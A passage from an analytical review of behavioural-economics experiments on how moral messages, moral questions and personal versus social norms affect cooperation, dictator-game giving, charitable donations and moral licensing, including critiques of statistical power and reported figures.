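Suppose that r and d are both 0.1 and the ideal is 2.5 points. The best contribution is then 1 point plus half of whatever the partner gives, and two such players settle at 2 points each. Now suppose a message raises the ideal to 3.5. A player whose partner has not seen the message and still gives 2 will give 3. If both have seen it and know that the other has, each will give 4. The message raises a player's ideal by one point in both cases, but reciprocity doubles its effect on giving when both players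 have seen it.

A message could even turn a stingy group into a generous one just by making everybody expect generosity, without changing anyone's values. A player who has no moral ideal (d = 0) but still likes to return generosity (r = 0.1) does best by contributing everything when the partner is likely to give more than 3 points, and nothing otherwise.

To test whether expectations matter, Dal Bó and Dal Bó ran a third experiment with another 136 students. This time the computer chose the golden rule or the blank message separately for each student within a group. Students knew that any other member had at most a 50% chance of having seen the same message, whereas in the first experiment they could be certain that their partner had.

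A fourth experiment, with 264 students, tested whether the message still works when students know their partner hasn't read it. Half of the students learned that their partner had seen a blank message. Of these, 66 read the golden rule and 66 saw a blank message themselves, and their partners did not know which. The game had only one round after the message, because in a longer game students might be kind to one partner in the hope that the kindness would spread through the group.

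| What students knew about their partner's message | Rise from round 10 to 11, golden rule | Rise from round 10 to 11, blank |
|---|---|---|
| Same as their own | 3.27 | 0.54 |
| At most a 50% chance that it was the same | 1.52 | 0.35 |
| Blank | 2.10 | 0.26 |

The golden rule had a smaller effect when students were unsure what others had read (p = 0.010), while the blank message had about the same effect as before. This is evidence for an expectation effect. When students knew their partner had seen a blank message, the golden rule still raised giving much more than a blank message did (p < 0.001). Dal Bó and Dal Bó take this as evidence for a preference effect, since both groups had the same information about their partners.

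I find the order of the last two rows awkward for this account.

If students give more when they expect more from a partner, they should give least to a partner who has certainly not read the golden rule. Yet students with such a partner gave more than students whose partner might have read it. The fourth experiment had only one round after the message, and each point was worth more money, which could explain this result. Students were also assigned at random only to the messages within each experiment, not to the experiments themselves. The evidence for the preference effect is stronger than the evidence for the expectation effect because it doesn't depend on comparing experiments.

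The evidence for the preference effect has a different weakness, because the third and fourth experiments had no plain suggestion as a control. In the first experiment, a plain suggestion raised contributions by about 1.4 points more than the blank message did, and in the fourth, the golden rule raised them by about 1.8 points more. Much of what looks like a change in students' values could therefore be willingness to go along with a request. Dal Bó and Dal Bó also never asked students what they expected their partners to give, so the evidence on expectations is indirect.

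### Why contributions fell again

At the end of the first experiment, 87% of students correctly identified the message their group had seen, so they had not simply forgotten it. They might have stopped caring about it, or they might have still cared but reacted to what their partners did.

Repeating the message doesn't stop contributions from falling. In Auckland, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit had groups of four play a public goods game with 10 tokens per round. Before round eleven, the experimenter handed out a message asking everyone to contribute all 10 tokens because "You will be helping yourself and everyone else in the group", and read it aloud before every later round. When players met new partners each round, they contributed about 8 tokens in round eleven, judging by average earnings, compared with 4 in a control group that had only paused. By round twenty, contributions had fallen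 to about 3.4 tokens, compared with 1 in the control group.

In a second Auckland experiment, the experimenter read the same message every fourth round. Some players expected to play all thirty rounds. Others thought they might be finished after round twenty-two, then learned that there would be eight more. Among players whose partners changed, those who had this surprise restart contributed about 4.4 tokens in the last round, compared with 1.2 for the others, although both groups heard the message in the same rounds. Average earnings over the whole game did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the result only suggests that a fresh start can bring back some cooperation that a repeated message cannot.

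Feedback about other players probably matters more. In *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009) had 36 people in Bari play ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of three, without any moral message. Half learned after each round what their partners had contributed and what they had earned, while the other half learned nothing until the end.

Contributions began at similar levels, at 35% of the endowment in the groups with feedback and 39% in those without. They then declined in the groups with feedback, averaging 24% over the ten rounds. They didn't decline in the groups without feedback, where they averaged 41%.

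Neugebauer and colleagues also paid players for guessing their partners' contributions correctly. Players who expected more gave more, a pattern called conditional cooperation, but most gave somewhat less than they expected from the others. This small selfish bias is enough to make giving decline. Suppose everyone gives 80% of what they expect. If they expect 5 points, they give 4, see that the others also gave 4, and expect 4 next time. They then give 3.2, then about 2.6, and so on, without changing their minds about what is right or how much they care about others.

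The golden rule's effect seems to have faded in much this way, with contributions falling from 4.38 to 3.43 to 2.58 points over the first three rounds after the message. On this reading, the message raised everyone's expectations at once, and students gradually found others slightly less generous than they had hoped. Punishment would then help by giving disappointed players a way to respond other than contributing less.

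But the Bari result has a second explanation, because players without feedback also learned nothing about their own earnings. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) describes a rival account of the usual decline, in which people may start out unsure how the game works and contribute less as they learn what earns them more. Burton-Chellew and West compared the two accounts in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using data from 237 published games, and learning from payoffs fitted the decline better. Hiding all results removes both disappointment and this kind of learning, so the Bari experiment can't distinguish between them.

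Learning alone doesn't easily explain the Berkeley results. The students had already played ten rounds when they read the message, and giving immediately became more common again. A player who was gradually learning that giving loses money should not have gone back to it because of a sentence about the golden rule. Learning might still explain part of the later fade, if students tried giving and saw again that keeping their points earned them more.

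Motivation may also wear out. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The members of each group, typically five people, shared responsibility for a loan and all lost access to future credit if they didn't repay it in full. Each member was therefore tempted to pay a little less and let the others make up the difference.

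During a loan, repayment fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. It rose by 4.24 points when a new loan began, after staff had reminded members of their duties to each other. The decline grew steeper with each new loan. Sabin and colleagues argue that learning and strategy can't explain these repeated rebounds, because the same people faced the same rules for years. In interviews, borrowers described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying".

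This is the restart effect outside the laboratory, with sums that mattered to the people involved. But the reminder always came with a new loan, so the study can't isolate the reminder's effect. The faster decline after each restart suggests that reminders, if they help, may become less effective with repetition.

These studies make it likely that the Berkeley fade was at least partly a reaction to the results students saw each round. A direct test would be to show players a moral message in the same public goods game and then hide the results of later rounds. Capraro and colleagues removed feedback from their own games for this reason.

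### Students who read exactly how much to give

All the participants were students at one American university and played for small sums. Their partners had always read a message too, even if it was blank, and participants knew the experimenter had written it. Who sends a message may matter. *Not just like starting over* reports that a message from a group's leader revived cooperation significantly more than a restart alone, with some evidence that repeating the message strengthened the effect.

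The moral messages also included the number 10, so students did not have to work out what the principle required. Dal Bó and Dal Bó therefore say their results don't show that every moral appeal would work. But the number may not have helped. They cite a 2004 study by Dale and Morgan in which recommending the maximum contribution worked less well than recommending an intermediate amount, and if anything reduced giving. An appeal to the golden rule that left the amount open might do worse because it is vague, or better because students could pick an amount they found reasonable.

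Dal Bó and Dal Bó also leave open whether students responded to the principles or to the word "moral". A message that called contributing moral without giving any principle would help tell these explanations apart.

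## Asking what is morally right: one's own view against society's

The Berkeley messages defined a moral action for students and stated how many points it required, whereas participants who are asked what is right have to work out both for themselves. Capraro and colleagues asked such questions before their dictator game and prisoner's dilemma, some about the participant's own view and some about society's.

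For each game they recruited 300 US residents through Mechanical Turk, accepting only workers with an approval rate above 90% on earlier tasks. Participants earned 40 cents plus whatever they made in the game.

Everyone first had to show that they understood the game. Dictators answered two questions, about which transfer would earn them the most and which would earn the other person the most. Players in the prisoner's dilemma answered four, because their partner also had a choice. One wrong answer ended the survey. Capraro and colleagues then randomly assigned the remaining participants to one of three groups, two of which answered a moral question. After removing people who failed the test or took part twice, they had 282 dictators and 257 players of the prisoner's dilemma.

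The two questions differed only in their opening, which used "personally think is" in the personal version and "think your society considers to be" in the society version.

The possible answers to both questions were the same options that participants would face a moment later. Dictators marked an amount between 0 and 20 cents as the right one, then chose how much to transfer. Players in the prisoner's dilemma marked either transferring their 10 cents or keeping them. So besides having morality brought to mind, participants who saw the prompt could, unlike the control group, contradict their own answer within seconds, for example by marking 10 cents as right and then giving 2.

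Asking what society considers morally right doesn't set up the same contradiction, because participants can report that society favours an equal split and still disagree with it. If they gave more only to be consistent with their own stated view, this wording should have had little effect.

### Results for each wording

The published paper reports the two wordings together. An earlier version, *What's the right thing to do?* (Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues, 2017), also gave the effect of each one. The table combines those effects with the control group's results and shows the number of participants in brackets.

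| | No question | Own view | Society's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, average share given | 21.2% (90) | 32.6% (94) | 28.6% (98) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperated | 32.9% (82) | 44.3% (88) | 51.7% (87) |

With the two wordings pooled, 48.0% of players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a rise of 15 percentage points (p = 0.023). Giving by dictators rose by 9.4 points. The two effects are about the same size in standard deviations, roughly 0.31 for cooperation and 0.36 for giving, because cooperation is all or nothing and so varies more between individuals.

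The society wording raised cooperation from 27 of 82 players to 45 of 87, so the wish to match one's own stated view can't be the whole explanation. Participants may also have felt drawn to the option they had just marked, regardless of whose standard it represented. A control group that marked an answer to a neutral question would have tested this.

The two wordings should be compared directly with each other, because two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, as they did with the golden rule message. In the dictator game, the personal wording had a clearly significant effect (p is about 0.002), while the society wording narrowly missed significance (about 0.06). In the prisoner's dilemma, the society wording had a significant effect (about 0.01) and the personal wording didn't (about 0.13). These results alone don't show that one's own view matters for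 altruism and society's view matters for cooperation.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Capraro and colleagues compared the personal and societal wordings and found no significant difference in the dictator game (p = 0.473) or the prisoner's dilemma (p = 0.327). They concluded that the two wordings gave similar results, pooled the data, and used only the personal wording in a later experiment.

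Pooling the wordings is reasonable for testing whether a moral question has any effect. Concluding that they work equally well is much harder to justify, because the experiment was too small to rule out a difference between them.

The published standard errors imply that giving varied between individual dictators with a standard deviation of about 26 points. With 94 people in one group and 98 in the other, the gap between two group averages would typically vary by chance by about

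26 × √(1/94 + 1/98) ≈ 3.75 points.

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap between the wordings has to be about 10.5 points, or 2.8 times the standard error. The moral questions together raised giving by 9.4 points, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the wordings only if that difference was larger than the whole effect of asking a moral question.

If the true effect on giving were 12 points for the personal wording and 6 for the society wording, the difference would matter to anyone choosing between them. An experiment of this size would still fail to detect it about two times in three.

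The personal wording had an observed advantage of 4 points. Allowing for chance, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for the society wording to an 11-point advantage for the personal one. To show that the wordings are practically equivalent, researchers would have to set the largest gap they would consider negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Just detecting a true gap of 4 points would take about 660 people per wording.

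The prisoner's dilemma is even less informative, because each player either cooperates or defects and the groups were slightly smaller. The true gap would have to be about 21 points for the comparison to detect it reliably, and the observed gap was about 7 points, in favour of the society wording.

The reported figures for the dictator game are also slightly inconsistent. The averages and standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.28 for the comparison of wordings, not the published 0.473. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma reproduces the published 0.327. A p-value of 0.28 wouldn't be significant either, so the conclusion stays the same, but the evidence for similarity is a little weaker than it looks.

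Capraro and colleagues also asked the questions at the start of two later experiments to test whether the effect carries over to a second game. The first decisions in these experiments repeat the original tests.

| Rise over the control group, in percentage points | Own view | Society's view |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, original experiment | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Dictator game, first repetition | 5.9 | not asked |
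| Dictator game, second repetition | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, original experiment | 11.4 | 18.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repetition | 7.5 | 14.6 |

Every effect is positive, and every repetition found a smaller effect than the original. This is common when chance inflates the result of a first experiment. Combining all the results, Capraro and colleagues estimated that a moral question raises dictator giving by 8.0 points and cooperation by 13.2. These are better estimates than the original results alone.

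In both the original and repeated experiments, the personal wording also led to more giving in the dictator game, while the society wording led to more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A player in the prisoner's dilemma may worry about being the only one to cooperate, and thinking about what society considers right may make the partner seem more likely to cooperate too. Dictators don't depend on another player's choice. But even with the original and repeated experiments combined, each gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The explanation is a good hypothesis for a larger experiment.

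### What the society wording asks about

Capraro and colleagues called the society condition "social" in the 2017 version and had renamed it "descriptive" by 2019, although the question was about an injunctive norm and neither experiment asked any group about other people's behaviour.

The label matters because the two kinds of norm can imply very different amounts. Dictators without a prompt gave about 4 cents out of 20, so someone who guessed correctly what most people do would have a low figure in mind, while someone thinking about what society considers right may well think of 10 cents. A reader who takes the label literally would conclude that thinking about other people's behaviour increases giving as much as thinking about one's own principles. The experiments did not test that, and the evidence from Krupka and Weber's dictators conflicts with the evidence from Sabato's donors.

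A third question, such as "how much do you think most people transfer?", would have tested a descriptive norm and required participants to mark an amount without any mention of morality.

The label may also have caused confusion in later work. In *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms on the trade-off* (2020), Human and Capraro define the injunctive norm as what a person believes others think is right, and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared it with the personal norm. But the 2019 paper had already made that comparison under another name, since the society wording closely fits their definition.

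The review *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* has a similar problem. It cites the effect of the personal wording as part of its case that personal norms drive dictator giving. The result shows that thinking about one's own view increases giving, but not that society's view matters less, because the society wording also increased giving and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two effects. The review's case for favoring personal norms therefore depends on its other evidence.

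### Prompting both norms in a game about equality

Human and Capraro compared the two norms in three preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk with 1,799 participants. They used the trade-off game, in which one player chooses how to divide money among three people. In one version, either everyone got 5, or one of the other players got 10 and the rest got 5. The person choosing gets 5 either way, so the game measures whether people prefer equality or a larger total when being moral costs them nothing.

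Human and Capraro renamed the options "Fair" and "Unfair" to bring the personal norm to mind. To bring the injunctive norm to mind, they kept neutral names but told participants that nine out of ten earlier players had judged the equal division morally right. In the control group, 33.2% chose the equal division, compared with 52.2% of those who saw the labels and 49.4% of those told about the earlier players. The difference between the two prompts was not significant (p = 0.589).

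Human and Capraro had predicted that the difference would be negligible. Preregistration protects against choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the data, but the two groups, with 172 and 180 people, were too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 15 points. For comparison, the prompts themselves raised equal choices by only 16 to 19 points. The 2019 experiments had the same weakness.

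The two prompts also differed in more than the norm they targeted, because the labels did not report anyone's opinion, while the other prompt reported the opinions of real people. But a participant who sees an option labeled "Unfair" could still infer that the researchers, or people in general, disapprove of it, so the labels may have worked partly through an injunctive norm.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence, because it set the norms against each other. With neutral names, 39.4% of participants chose equality, compared with 61.1% with the labels. Adding a message that nine out of ten people favoured equality made no detectable difference (p = 0.857). But a message that nine out of ten favoured the larger total significantly reduced the share who chose the option labelled "Fair" (p = 0.004). Some participants followed the label and others followed the majority.

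Human and Capraro suggest that some people want to do what is right and respond to whichever norm is brought to mind. If both norms recommend the same option, a second prompt adds nothing, because the first has already influenced everyone who cares about doing what is right. People have to choose between the norms only when they conflict. This would also explain why two differently worded questions both raised giving in the 2019 experiments. Most participants probably believe that they and their society agree about sharing 20 cents, so both questions would lead them to the same answer.

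In a third experiment, Human and Capraro looked for traits that predict which norm people follow. They found weak evidence that people who like to be seen as moral are more likely to side with the majority, but no clear evidence that people for whom morality is central to their self-image are more likely to follow the personal norm.

### Measuring what people believe instead of prompting it

Other researchers have studied which beliefs predict behaviour without trying to change it. Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2021), in *Personal norms in the online public good game*, measured all three kinds of norm separately. They put 164 people from the UK into groups of four and gave each person 10 tokens and one chance to contribute to a shared account. Each token contributed returned 0.6 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.4 tokens and the group as a whole gained 1.4.

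Afterwards, participants reported how much they thought one ought to contribute. They also guessed how much the other members had contributed and how much those members believed one ought to contribute, and earned a small bonus for correct guesses.

About 65% of participants had contributed exactly the amount they thought was right. About a quarter had contributed the amount they expected from others, and about a quarter the amount they thought others approved of, with some people counted in more than one group. Catola and colleagues entered all three beliefs into one statistical model. Each extra token a participant thought it right to contribute went with about one extra token contributed, and each extra token expected from others went with about 0.6 extra. The amount participants thought others approved of had a slightly negative relationship with contributions once the other two beliefs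 were taken into account.

Personal norms were the strongest predictor, followed by expectations about what others do, which the 2019 moral questions didn't ask about. Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) also found that personal norms best explained contributions in a game with two shared accounts. People who expected others to favour one account put more into it and less into the other.

The 2021 data also suggest why the personal wording might work better than the society wording in some settings. On average, participants held a higher standard for how much one ought to contribute than they believed other people held (p < 0.0001). If dictators also see themselves as stricter than society, asking about society brings a lower amount to mind. The amounts that dictators on Mechanical Turk marked as right could help show whether this is true of them.

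Participants in this study reported their norms after contributing, so some may have adjusted their idea of what is right to fit what they had done. For example, someone who kept 8 tokens may find it more comfortable to report that 2 is the right amount to contribute. To check for this, Catola and colleagues asked 104 other people the same questions without having them play, and found no significant difference in the average answers.

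This check is weaker than it looks because it compares only averages. If people who gave little lower their stated norm and people who gave a lot raise it, the average can stay the same while the link between norms and behaviour becomes stronger.

*Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* raises a related concern about its own finding that personal norms, but not social norms, predicted later cooperation. People like to see themselves as consistent, so they may have adjusted their personal norm before deciding, to justify what they were about to do. Self-serving answers could also undermine a prompt. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), a review, describes a 2023 experiment in which participants could overpay themselves for a task they had finished, and prompting their personal norm led to more self-serving behaviour. A person asked for their own view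 can decide that they deserve the money, which is harder to do when they are asked for society's view.

### Private and public decisions

Bašić and Verrina reduced the problem of self-justification by separating the questions from the decisions. Their 250 participants rated the actions in four games online, then played those games for money in a Cologne laboratory about four weeks later, without having known that they would. In the dictator game, participants' ratings of their own view and of society's differed in half of all cases. Such differences are needed to tell which norm people follow.

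Bašić and Verrina then estimated how much weight people gave to money, to their own ratings and to society's. Their model extends the one Gächter and colleagues used:

satisfaction = value of the money kept + γ × society's rating + δ × own rating

Here γ and δ (delta) are the weights on the two norms. The ratings run from −1 to 1, so one step on the six-point scale is 0.4. For the dictator game, the estimated weights were 0.76 per euro kept, 0.80 for society's rating and 1.42 for one's own. A one-step increase in one's own rating was therefore worth 1.42 × 0.4 / 0.76, or about 75 euro cents, when there was €10 to divide. A one-step increase in society's rating was worth about 42 cents.

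Both weights are uncertain, and in this game chance could explain the difference between them. Across all four games, the personal norm more clearly had the larger weight. Both norms helped predict behaviour, and a model with both usually did better than a model with only one.

These decisions were private. Other participants learned at the start that they would have to stand up at the end, say their first name and read out what they had chosen. In the dictator game, the weight on society's rating rose to about 2.06, while the weight on people's own rating barely changed, at 1.61. A step up in society's rating was worth about €1.08, compared with 84 cents for a step up in their own. The weight on society's rating also rose significantly in a dictator game with a tax on transfers, but not in the other two games.

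Human and Capraro summarise an experiment in which Schram and Charness (2015) found the same thing by changing what people knew. Telling dictators what other dictators considered right affected their decisions only when those decisions were public. This is better evidence of cause and effect than Bašić and Verrina's estimates, because Bašić and Verrina measured norms without changing them. Something else about a person, such as how much they care about strangers, could shape both their ratings and their giving.

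The 2019 participants answered their moral question alone at a computer, and nobody they knew would find out what they gave. If Bašić and Verrina are right, society's opinion matters least in this setting, and the small advantage of the personal wording among dictators fits that. Since the society wording did nearly as well in private, it might do better than the personal one when people have to announce what they gave.

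## Later games and charity: how far the effect carries

Participants in the moral-question experiments made their decision seconds after answering. Capraro and colleagues ran three more experiments on Mechanical Turk to test for spillover, which is an effect of a prompt on a later choice that has no prompt of its own.

### A second dictator game

The simplest test repeats the same kind of decision. Capraro and colleagues recruited 200 people and, after the same exclusions as before, analysed the choices of 172. Some played the 20-cent dictator game after the question about their own view, and the others played it without a question. All of them then played another dictator game without a question.

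The second game had 40 cents to divide, in steps of 4 cents instead of 2. Capraro and colleagues changed the stakes because people tend to stick to a number they have just used, which psychologists call anchoring. A dictator who gave 10 cents in the first game might give 10 again without thinking about right and wrong. Since the question raises giving in the first game, such repetition would also raise it in the second and look like a lasting effect of the question.

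The new stakes only partly solve the problem, because dictators who could no longer repeat an amount could still easily repeat a share. Both games offered eleven amounts, and each position on the list was the same share of the money in both, so someone who picked the middle option twice gave 10 of 20 cents and then 20 of 40.

Participants played the second game without knowing the outcome of the first, so unlike the Berkeley students, they couldn't keep giving just because a partner had been generous.

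Dictators who had answered the question in the first game gave 25.5% of their money (about 10 cents) in the second, and the others gave 18.0% (about 7 cents; p = 0.019). The question had raised giving by 5.9 percentage points in the first game, and the gap in the second was 7.5 points, so the effect did not appear to fade. But the sample was small, and the p-value implies that the true gap in the second game could be anywhere from about 1 point to about 14, so the effect could still have mostly disappeared.

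### From one game to another

Capraro and colleagues then tested whether the effect carries over to a different kind of decision. They recruited 600 people, analysed 537, and split them into six groups. Three groups played the dictator game and then the prisoner's dilemma, and three played them in the opposite order. Before the first game, one group in each order was asked for its own view, one was asked for society's view, and one was asked nothing. No group was asked a question before the second game.

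In the second game, participants who had answered a question passed on an average of 36.8% of their money, compared with 30.9% for those who had not. These averages combine both games, counting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as passing on 100% and defection as 0%.

Separately, none of the four comparisons behind this result was significant.

| Question before the first game | Second game | p-value |
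|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, own view | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.110 |
| Dictator game, society's view | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.309 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, society's view | Dictator game | 0.348 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, own view | Dictator game | 0.889 |

Capraro and colleagues expected this, because a spillover is probably only a fraction of the original effect and is therefore harder to detect. They expressed each spillover as a ratio:

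ratio = rise in the second game / rise in the first game

If a question raises giving by 10 points in the first game and by 6 in the second, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 0 means none of the effect carried over, and a ratio of 1 means all of it did. A small meta-analysis then combined the four ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The combined ratio was 0.633, so about 63% of the effect carried over (p = 0.034). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.047 to 1.219, or from almost nothing to more than the whole effect.

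Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because the four comparisons share two control groups. Both comparisons in the top half of the table use the same baseline, the cooperation of players who had been dictators without being asked a question. If those players happened to be unusually selfish, the effect would look larger in both comparisons. The bottom half has the same problem with its own control group. A standard meta-analysis treats all four comparisons as independent, so it would count one chance result as two separate findings.

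To estimate the size of the error, suppose all groups are equally large and chance gives each group's average a variance of v. The difference between two groups then has a variance of 2v. The average of two independent differences has a variance of v, but if both differences use the same control group, it is 1.5v (v from the control group, plus v/2 from the average of the two prompted groups). The standard error should therefore be up to about 1.22 times as large (√1.5 ≈ 1.22), which would raise the p-value from 0.034 to about 0.08.

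A direct comparison of the two overall averages leads to a similar conclusion. If individual choices varied about as much as in the original experiments, the 5.9-point gap is roughly 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.1.

Dividing by the first effect adds another problem because that effect is also uncertain. Asking people for their own view raised cooperation by 7.5 points in the first game, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero. Small changes in a denominator near zero can make the ratio very large or very small.

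One study also gives some reason to doubt that the effect carries over between different games at all. In *The not so gentle push*, D'Adda, Capraro and Tavoni (2015) used a similar sequence, a dictator game followed by either another dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. They tried to raise giving in the first game with a default option, information about social norms, financial incentives or a regulation. Only the incentives and the regulation produced a positive spillover, and only when the second game was another dictator game.

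Of these four, information about a norm is the most similar to a moral question, and its effect didn't carry over even to the same game. People who work out for themselves what is right may remember it better than people who are told what others do, which could explain why the moral question's effect carried over better. On this evidence, an effect on a second dictator game is reasonably likely, and an effect on a different game is possible but unproven.

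### The question or the first choice

The two games in these experiments were only a few minutes apart, a limitation that Capraro and colleagues acknowledge.

Participants may still be thinking about what is right when they reach the second game, or the question may have affected only their choice in the first. A dictator who has just given half of 20 cents may give half of 40 because keeping everything now would feel inconsistent. In that case the prompt has no lasting effect of its own, and any other way of getting the same person to give half at first would raise later giving just as much.

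Heger and Slonim, in *Altruism Begets Altruism*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They varied how many people gave at first by randomly assigning the default, which is the option people get if they don't choose another. This let them measure how giving now affects giving later. Giving now raised the probability of giving later by 66% to 200%. The effect came from people's choice to give, not from the default that had encouraged it.

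Heger and Slonim interpret this using self-perception theory, the idea in psychology that people learn what they are like partly by watching what they do. On this view, someone who has given money concludes that they are generous and then acts generously.

Their result shows that a first choice can carry over without any moral message. It doesn't settle what happened in the experiments by Capraro and colleagues, because a default isn't a moral question. If the same thing happened there, the ratio of 0.633 measures how much one extra point of giving in the first game adds to giving in the second. A prompt that didn't change the first choice would then have no effect on the second.

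The two explanations lead to different predictions about people who answer a moral question but don't play the first game. If the question itself has a lasting effect, they should still give more a few minutes later. If the effect lasts only through the choice made in the first game, they should give about as much as people who never saw a question. The experiments with two games didn't include a group that answered the question but skipped the first game.

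### Donations after a question about something else

The charity experiment comes closer to having one. Its participants had made no earlier decision about sharing money, so they had no earlier generosity to match, and in most sessions the moral question was about a game they never played.

Capraro and colleagues recruited 1,800 people and analysed data from 1,662 of them. Participants earned 50 cents for a five-minute survey and could then give some of it away. Half of the requests were for Emergency, which treats victims of war, and the others were for Give for France, which supported victims of the attack in Nice on 14 July 2016. The experiment ran from 15 to 17 July.

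It had three sessions, which differed in the question and in the amounts people could give:

- In one session, the question was what is morally right when you see a stranger in need, and the possible answers were to help or not to help. Participants could donate all 50 cents or nothing.
- In another, participants read the instructions of a dictator game and answered what would be right in it. They could donate any amount.
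- The remaining session was the same, but participants also had to show that they understood the game. The control group solved equivalent sums, such as which number makes 20 − x as large as possible, so that both groups lost people for the same reason.

Participants who had answered a moral question donated more to both charities.

| Charity | No question | Moral question | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
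| Emergency | 5.85 cents | 8.29 cents | 0.029 |
| Give for France | 8.93 cents | 13.04 cents | 0.001 |

The paper's text also gives these donations as percentages of the 50 cents, but it appears to swap two of them. It lists 17.9% for prompted donors to Emergency, who gave 8.29 cents (16.6%), and 16.6% for unprompted donors to Give for France, who gave 8.93 cents (17.9%).

Capraro and colleagues estimate that the question raised donations by about 44% overall. Donations rose by 2.4 cents for Emergency and 4.1 cents for Give for France, or about 5 and 8 percentage points of the money people had earned. A moral question raised giving by a similar amount, 8 percentage points, in their dictator games.

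The effect also appeared in the all-or-nothing session, where participants either kept their 50-cent payment or donated all of it. The question raised the average donation there by about 4.9 cents (p = 0.018), which means about one more person in ten donated.

Capraro and colleagues compare the 44% with a fundraising study by Landry and colleagues, in which entering donors into a lottery for a cash prize raised 47% more money. A moral question is cheaper than a prize, but the two studies had different participants, charities and starting amounts, so the percentages don't show that a question would work as well as a lottery in the same campaign.

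A more serious concern is the demand effect, especially in the session where people chose between helping and not helping a stranger in need just before being asked for money. Capraro and colleagues accept that this may explain their results, but argue that it isn't a problem because following an experimenter's wishes is itself a form of sensitivity to norms. That is a fair answer for a charity that only wants to raise more money, but a weaker one for anyone who wants to know whether the question changed how much people cared about the victims.

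The donation also came directly after the question, so this experiment doesn't test whether the effect lasts. It does show that thinking about what is right in one situation can change behaviour in another. This counts somewhat against the idea that people give more only to stay consistent with an earlier gift, though they may still have wanted to live up to the view they had just stated.

### The opposite prediction

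Giving more in one game could also make people give less in the next. Moral licensing is the claim that acting or feeling morally good makes people behave less well afterwards, as if they had earned the right to be selfish. It predicts that a dictator who gives 10 cents instead of 4 because of a moral question will feel they have done their part and keep more the next time. A prompt could then raise giving in the first game and lower it by as much in the second.

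Capraro and colleagues ran their later experiments partly because of this risk. They cite studies in which people gave less to charity after a choice they considered moral, or cheated and stole more after buying environmentally friendly products.

A well-known study by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) reported two licensing effects. People who wrote a story about themselves using words for positive traits, such as "caring", later donated less to charity than people who used neutral words. They also cooperated less in an imagined business decision. Both effects were medium-sized (d = 0.62 and 0.59), but each condition had only 14 to 17 people, and both confidence intervals included zero.

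Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated this work with much larger samples.

In their first attempt, 105 students in the Netherlands copied out nine positive, negative or neutral words, used them in a story about themselves, and could then pledge money to a good cause. The kind of words made no significant difference to their pledges. In the second, 150 students wrote the same kinds of story and then imagined running a factory that had agreed to filter its toxic gases 60% of the time, which cost the factory money but benefited society. Again, the words made no significant difference to how long students said they would run the filters.

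For the last attempt, Blanken and colleagues recruited 940 people on Mechanical Turk and measured both giving and cooperation. That sample gave them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26, less than half the size of the original effects. People who had written about their good traits gave about as much as the neutral group (p = 0.729), and the kind of words did not affect cooperation. Pooling all three attempts with the original experiments gave a licensing effect of d = 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

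These attempts could have missed a real effect because between 44% and 56% of participants didn't follow the writing instructions. Some wrote about somebody else, and others used the words to describe what they were not. In the two student experiments, Blanken and colleagues separately analyzed the people who had written about their own good traits and still found no licensing, but those groups were small (28 and 42 people).

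Estimates of moral licensing in the wider literature have shrunk in the same way. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated the effect at d = 0.31, but found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, a warning sign of selective reporting. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, which reduced the estimate to −0.05 with one and 0.18 with the other.

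Licensing may still be real in some settings. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, sorted 115 experiments by whether somebody could see what participants did. After correcting for publication bias, they found a licensing effect of g = 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they weren't. They attribute the difference to reputation, because people who have shown others that they are good can behave a little worse afterwards without losing that good impression, which someone alone at a computer hasn't made.

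Rotella and colleagues compared different studies rather than randomly assigning people to be observed, so something else about the observed studies could explain their result. But their account fits the experiments by Capraro and colleagues well, because those participants decided anonymously online, where licensing would not be expected to cancel out the effect of the question. Licensing might be more likely to do so when people answer a moral question in front of others.

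*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 effects of doing, recalling or imagining something good. Licensing, in which a good deed leads people to behave worse afterwards, appeared reliably when researchers measured a later bad behaviour, such as cheating (g = 0.25), but not when they measured a later good one, such as giving.

The opposite pattern, in which one good act leads to another, was reliable only in "foot-in-the-door" studies (g = 0.44), where a researcher makes a small request that most people accept, then a larger one. In one study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The experiments with two dictator games have a similar structure, since people make a 20-cent decision and then a 40-cent one. The higher giving in the second game is therefore roughly what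 we would expect from Ferguson and colleagues' results, even if people had forgotten the moral question by then.

### From minutes to months

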